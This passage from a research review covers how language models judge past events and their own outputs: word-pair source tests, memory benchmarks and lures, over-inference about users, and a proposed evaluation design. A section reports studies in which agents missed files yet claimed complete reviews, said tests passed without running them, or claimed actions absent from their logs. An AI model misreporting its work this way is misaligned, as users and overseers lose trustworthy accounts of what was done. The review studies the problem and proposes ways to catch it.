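Anthropic's random words resemble the first row, and good forgeries resemble the last. A longer reply offers more evidence, because small differences in style add up, but a skilful imitation removes them. (If the program always picks the most probable word, a model could in principle detect any departure from it.)

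This kind of judgment is close to familiarity. The model accepts text as its own if it resembles what the model would have written, but has no separate trace of having written it. This does no harm when the transcript's role markers are accurate, because they show who wrote what.

### Finding the weak part

The word-pair test had accurate source markers, but they helped less than it might seem. The model had to repeat each supplied word, so its own turns contained both the supplied words and the ones it had generated. Marking every token with its source wouldn't change this. Only the user's earlier message showed whether the user had supplied a word or left a blank. However, the repetition doesn't fully explain the models' answers, because a model that used only its own turns would tend to answer "internal", and most of the models leaned towards "external".

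Attention itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, because Llama 3.3 is an ordinary transformer and did well with the same markers. The weak part is most likely the learned ability to find the relevant earlier message and draw the right conclusion from it. But nobody has run this test on current frontier models, and several changes to it would help show where the failure occurs.

| Change to the word-pair test | What the result would show |
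|---|---|
| Add 100,000 tokens of other conversation before the questions | If d′ falls, attention has more trouble finding the message in a longer record |
| Ask the model to quote the user's original message before judging | If the quotation is right and the judgment wrong, the model finds the record but misuses it |
| Let the model acknowledge supplied words without repeating them | If d′ rises, the repetition was hiding who spoke first |
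| Supply words that the model itself chose in another run | If d′ falls, the model had been judging by what it would probably say |
| Move some of the model's own words into the user's turns | If the answers follow the move, the model relies on the transcript and has no independent record |

The tester should set the context length explicitly and confirm that every study pair is still in context at the end. Fifty runs with 20 pairs each would give 1,000 judgments per condition. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of accuracy for a model with a d′ of 1 would be about 1.5 percentage points, so a modest change would be visible.

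## Whether an added memory improves judgments about the past

Advocates of record stores and episodic modules expect them to reduce false claims about the past. Sceptics expect a model with an added memory to recall more real events but to accept invented ones as readily as before, because most of these memories search by similarity and a plausible invented event resembles something stored.

Most memory tests can't show whether an added memory improves judgments about the past, because they ask almost entirely about events that occurred. Suppose a tester lists 100 real events and 100 invented ones and asks whether each took place. The table shows five possible results. The last column is a score, with one point added for each real event accepted and three subtracted for each invented event accepted.

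| | Real events accepted | Invented events accepted | Overall accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 | 50% | −200 |
| Model without a memory | 80 | 40 | 70% | −40 |
| With a memory, as advocates expect | 90 | 10 | 90% | 60 |
| With a memory, as sceptics expect | 90 | 40 | 75% | −30 |
| No memory, but readier to say yes | 90 | 57 | 66.5% | −81 |

A system that accepts everything scores 100 per cent on recall and 50 per cent overall. A test with only the real events would also give the last three systems the same score, even though the last one has no memory. It is the model from the second row with a lower cut-off, and its d′ is still about 1.1.

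Psychologists deal with this by adding plausible lures, which take work to write. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) used language models to produce them because it required so many.

### How often the tests ask about nothing

The two most widely used tests of long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, include questions that a system should decline to answer. *DeferMem* (2026) explains that LoCoMo's "adversarial" questions ask for something the conversation doesn't support. But developers often leave out the adversarial questions, as they did when evaluating CAST and CLAM. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports results on 1,540 LoCoMo questions in four categories, none of them adversarial.

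LongMemEval has 470 answerable questions and 30 that a system should decline to answer, according to *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026). A system could therefore score 94 per cent by answering the 470 correctly and inventing answers to the other 30. Agent Zero Memory's reported score is 95.6 per cent, or 478 correct out of 500, so it must have correctly declined at least eight of the 30 and may have declined them all.

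Some evaluations discourage caution. *Memanto* (2026) uses prompts designed to reduce refusals on ambiguous questions, and treats these refusals as an artefact of the evaluation. That may be fair when the history contains an answer, but the prompts could also make a system more likely to invent one.

Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi designed a test with this problem in mind in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025). They side with the advocates, arguing that people can tell real events from imagined ones because they tie memories to a time and place. A language model writes a book in which each chapter describes one event, with a date, a location, a main character and an action. Some names and places recur in many chapters. The model being tested must then use some of these details to find others, such as every date on which a certain person visited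 a certain museum. The number of matching events ranges from zero to more than six, so a system that always reports a match will sometimes be wrong. The GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3.1 models tested, which are now old, all had trouble with several related events, even in books of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, used this test to evaluate a memory that tracks each character's role, location and date. In one example, the question was where and when a man called Carter Stewart had given talks at scientific conferences. One rival system missed a location and invented two, and another invented three. On a book of 200 chapters, the new memory had an F1 score of 0.85, the best in the comparison. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of listed items that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct items that the system lists:

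F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, so a system with 0.85 for both scores 0.85, the same as one that never lists a false item but finds only 74 per cent of the true ones. Rajesh and colleagues also report less hallucination, but the F1 score alone could not establish that.

### Thirteen systems on the same conversations

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison in *MemTrace*. They tested 13 systems on the conversation histories of 20 users. Three were language models that read the whole history. The other ten searched the history or a memory built from it, then passed what they found to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answer. Because all ten used the same model to write answers, the differences among them come mainly from the memory.

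Some questions were about facts that the user had never mentioned, and a good system would decline to answer them. Others, such as how someone likes a city they never moved to, contained a false premise that a good system would correct. The table covers nine of the ten systems (the tenth was another plain search, with similar results). The first column gives the share of current facts that each system recalled at the last two of eight points in the history.

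| | Current facts recalled | Invented an answer about a fact never mentioned | Corrected a false premise | Invented an answer to a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search by keyword | 39.9% | 3.4% | 76.7% | 3.6% |
| Plain search by similarity | 43.4% | 3.6% | 68.3% | 6.9% |
| HippoRAG | 45.4% | 5.2% | 80.2% | 11.1% |
| SimpleMem | 43.8% | 7.6% | 74.0% | 12.6% |
| REMem | 43.1% | 3.6% | 35.1% | 4.9% |
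| AMem | 42.0% | 2.6% | 20.1% | 1.1% |
| Mem0 | 31.5% | 0.7% | 14.6% | 2.7% |
| Mem-T | 40.4% | 8.6% | 73.0% | 11.4% |
| MIRIX | 26.4% | 2.9% | 57.1% | 18.1% |

These results don't fit either side's prediction well. All the systems rarely invented answers about unmentioned facts, which is better than sceptics might expect. But plain similarity search was also good at this, and the more elaborate memories didn't consistently improve on it. REMem, whose developers describe it as an episodic memory, matched plain similarity search on recall and unmentioned facts, but corrected only half as many false premises.

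Mem0 invented the fewest answers about unmentioned facts, but it also recalled little and declined to answer 82.5 per cent of the questions with a false premise. Caution seems to explain much of its low rate of invented answers. A rough check is to count a correct recall as a hit and an invented answer about an unmentioned fact as a false alarm. The plain searches then have a d′ of 1.5 to 1.6, and the last six systems in the table range from 1.1 (Mem-T) to 2.0 (Mem0). Mem0's lead is fragile, because a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would lower its d′ to about 1.6. The measure also applies only loosely here, since failing to recall a fact isn't the same as denying it.

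Storage failures rarely caused the wrong answers. In a separate sample of 300 questions, a simple search found the right session for 279, but the 13 systems had answered between 69 and 88 per cent of those incorrectly. When Long and colleagues gave the answering model the exact evidence, it answered more than 80 per cent of the failed questions correctly. That model, GPT-4o mini, is old, and a newer one might make better use of what the search finds.

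Long and colleagues took their conversations from *HaluMem* (2025), in which every memory system tested answered fewer than 70 per cent of questions correctly. Neither the number of unmentioned facts nor their changes to the questions controls how closely an absent fact resembles a recorded one. The sceptics' argument depends on that resemblance.

### When the invention resembles the record

The sceptics' best evidence comes from word lists like the one that makes people falsely remember hearing "needle". People falsely remember the missing word about 55 per cent of the time. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reproduced this with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for a similarity search. The search accepted a word if it was close enough to the studied ones. Even with a cut-off that rejected every unrelated word, it accepted 14 of the 24 missing words, one from each list.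 That is 58.3 per cent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the close match with people may be partly luck. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) found that the rate differed almost threefold between two such searches.

But *The Price of Meaning* also reports that language models accepted none of the lures when they reasoned about them explicitly. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models read 12 lists and then answered questions about individual words, and the larger ones didn't falsely recognize the lures. So a similarity search can produce false recognition, and a model can correct it by reading the original entry. A summary may not be enough for this because it may have lost the detail that matters, and an adapter has no list to reread.

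The model must also check the memory entry carefully, which is hardest when the entry almost answers the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) found that failures were concentrated where stored evidence partly overlapped with the question, and that systems did better with little or nearly complete overlap.

Another way to test false recognition is to delete the relevant memory and see whether the system still behaves as if it were there. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) did this with conversations that set a constraint early and later called for a reminder of it. A gate used similarity to decide whether to bring up a memory. With the constraint removed, the gate still fired in 16 to 37 per cent of conversations, because the other messages were on the same topic. A test that kept the constraint in every conversation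 would have missed these errors.

### Claims about users that nobody made

An added memory can also preserve a false claim that the model itself introduced. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, studied what they call over-inference, in which a model asserts things about a user that the evidence doesn't support. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for example that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's flat. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups:

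- restatements of what the person had said;
- reasonable inferences, one common-sense step away;
- stereotypes, such as a minimalist flat for a software engineer;
- fabrications, with no basis in the three facts.

The last two count as over-inference and made up between 35 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 49 per cent (Qwen3-8B) of each model's claims. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator who didn't know the judge's decisions agreed with the judge 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim was supported.

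The tasks explain part of the high rate. Describing a stranger's flat encourages models to make things up, and 57.8 per cent of claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27.0 per cent in the gift task. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and link each item to its evidence, the judge rejected only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the items, so the models could evidently keep to the evidence when asked to. The study measures only whether claims were supported, because the judge ignored whether they were true of the invented person.

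Such inventions do more harm once they are stored in memory. In a small pilot with two invented people, each model updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. The average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's profiles grew from 18.5 to 125, partly because the models had instructions to keep earlier entries. But GPT-5.5 still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the person described visiting a big city for the first time, and the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a later contradiction. *Memory Helps, but Confabulation Misleads* (2025) similarly found that, with video, accurate descriptions of earlier events helped a model understand later ones, while its own mistaken descriptions misled it.

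Asking models to check themselves is a poor way to choose between them. Qwen3-8B classed only 13 per cent of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, although the judge gave it the highest rate. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero. A model's own audit was more useful for ranking its responses against one another, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.83. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling every stored item as stated, inferred from named evidence, or generated without evidence. Such labels could keep a flat that the model invented from being treated a month later as something the user said, though they would not prevent the invention itself.

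### An anecdote about a denied memory

Models can also make the opposite error and deny something that did happen. A developer who runs a language model with an external memory, and logs everything the model receives, described a case in 2026. She had told the system that she had finished a course. Six days later she mentioned it again, adding that she wasn't sure it knew. It replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of previous conversations, although her earlier message was in its prompt, labelled as part of a past conversation.

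She searched 88 calls in which the system had received stored memories and found no other denial of this kind. This is an anecdote about one system, and her search could have missed denials worded differently. Even if the calls were independent, one case in 88 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 6 per cent. The model may have overlooked the message or produced a stock chatbot phrase. Either way, the record was available and the model's statement about its own memory was wrong.

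Earlier that day, the logging software had recorded a refusal that never happened. The system accepted the record as its own memory and added details to it. An episodic memory would not have prevented that mistake, because the false event was already in the record.

### Agents that report work they didn't do

Agents offer a cleaner test of memory for one's own actions, because software can log every command. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as a company's code or a set of mathematical proofs, that fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools, then compared the touched files with the agent's final report. The table breaks down the 1,140 runs.

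| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Requiring six of the models to delegate parts of the work to other agents improved coverage, but the agents still did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete.

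Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to all agent work. The study still counts against the idea that false reports come from a missing memory, because the record of which files the agent had opened was in its own context. The researchers suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this.

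*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another agent claimed to have created a request to merge code, but its log contained no command to create one. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes the reverse error, in which an agent said that a suspicious file had never run, although independent logs recorded 19 executions.

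Logs can expose these errors, but there is less evidence that checking the logs makes agents' reports more accurate. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a reminder to compare the report with the actions taken increased false reports. It is safer not to leave the comparison to the agent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that logs tool calls and commands separately, in files the agent can read but not change. A second program then compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates, among other things, a fabrication rate.

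Even a perfect log can't confirm everything an agent claims about its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested one part of a plugin with a simulated connection. The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. A log could confirm that the test finished, but not that the plugin would start. The paper's automatic checker also missed some false claims and raised false alarms, so the paper recommends using such checks to support human review.

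### A test that would compare the proposals

A fair comparison would use the same base model in every version. The first version would have the whole history in its context window, the second a plain search, the third a store of dated records that may return no result, and the fourth an episodic module. The tester could then give each version source labels or train it to abstain. All versions that retrieve text should have the same limit on how much they can pass to the model. Otherwise, the test would partly measure the amount of text supplied.

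The most important part of the test is the lures, which are plausible events left out of the history. The tester would write events in pairs that sound equally likely, such as a fire alarm test on the eleventh Monday and one on the twelfth, and toss a coin to decide which goes into the history and which becomes the lure. A model without the history should accept both equally often, which the tester can verify before starting. Some lures should change a date or a person, and others should combine halves of two real events. Gruaz (2025) included such combination errors in a benchmark for memory models and found that none of the models tested behaved like people on all its measures. The tester could also model lures on the distracting sessions in *UTILMEM* (2026), which share words and meaning with the evidence but don't help to answer the question.

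The events should take place in a simulated office, so that the tester knows what happened as well as what people said. For each event, the tester would then ask separately what the message said, where it came from and whether the event happened.

| What happened in the simulation | What the history contains | Who reported it? | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm test took place | An entry from the alarm system | The alarm system | Yes |
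| The supplier stayed solvent | A colleague's rumour of bankruptcy, then the court register | The colleague | No |
| A private telephone call took place | Nothing | Nobody | Can't tell |
| The agent deleted no database | A complete log of its actions | Nobody | No |

A store that repeats the rumour accurately would give the right answers about content and source but the wrong answer about whether the event occurred. The last two rows test whether a system can tell when a missing record is evidence that an event did not happen. Most current tests would treat these rows alike because the history contains no report of the event in either case.

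A correct "yes" or "no" could score one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong "no" minus one. A wrong "yes" would score minus three, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 75 per cent. Where the right answer is "can't tell", abstaining should score one point. The tester should give the model these rules in advance. The tester should also report false acceptances separately and calculate d′, since a system could raise its score just by becoming more cautious.

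With 400 real events and 400 lures per version, a fall in false acceptance from 30 to 20 per cent would be more than three times its standard error. The tester should spread the questions over many separate histories, because answers about the same history are not independent. If an episodic module accepted fewer close lures than plain search at the same rate of recall, the result would support the advocates. If it did so only for lures unlike any stored entry, the sceptics would be right about the cases that matter most. In either case, the tester should repeat the failed questions with the correct entry placed in the context window, to find out whether the memory failed to supply the entry or the model failed to use it.
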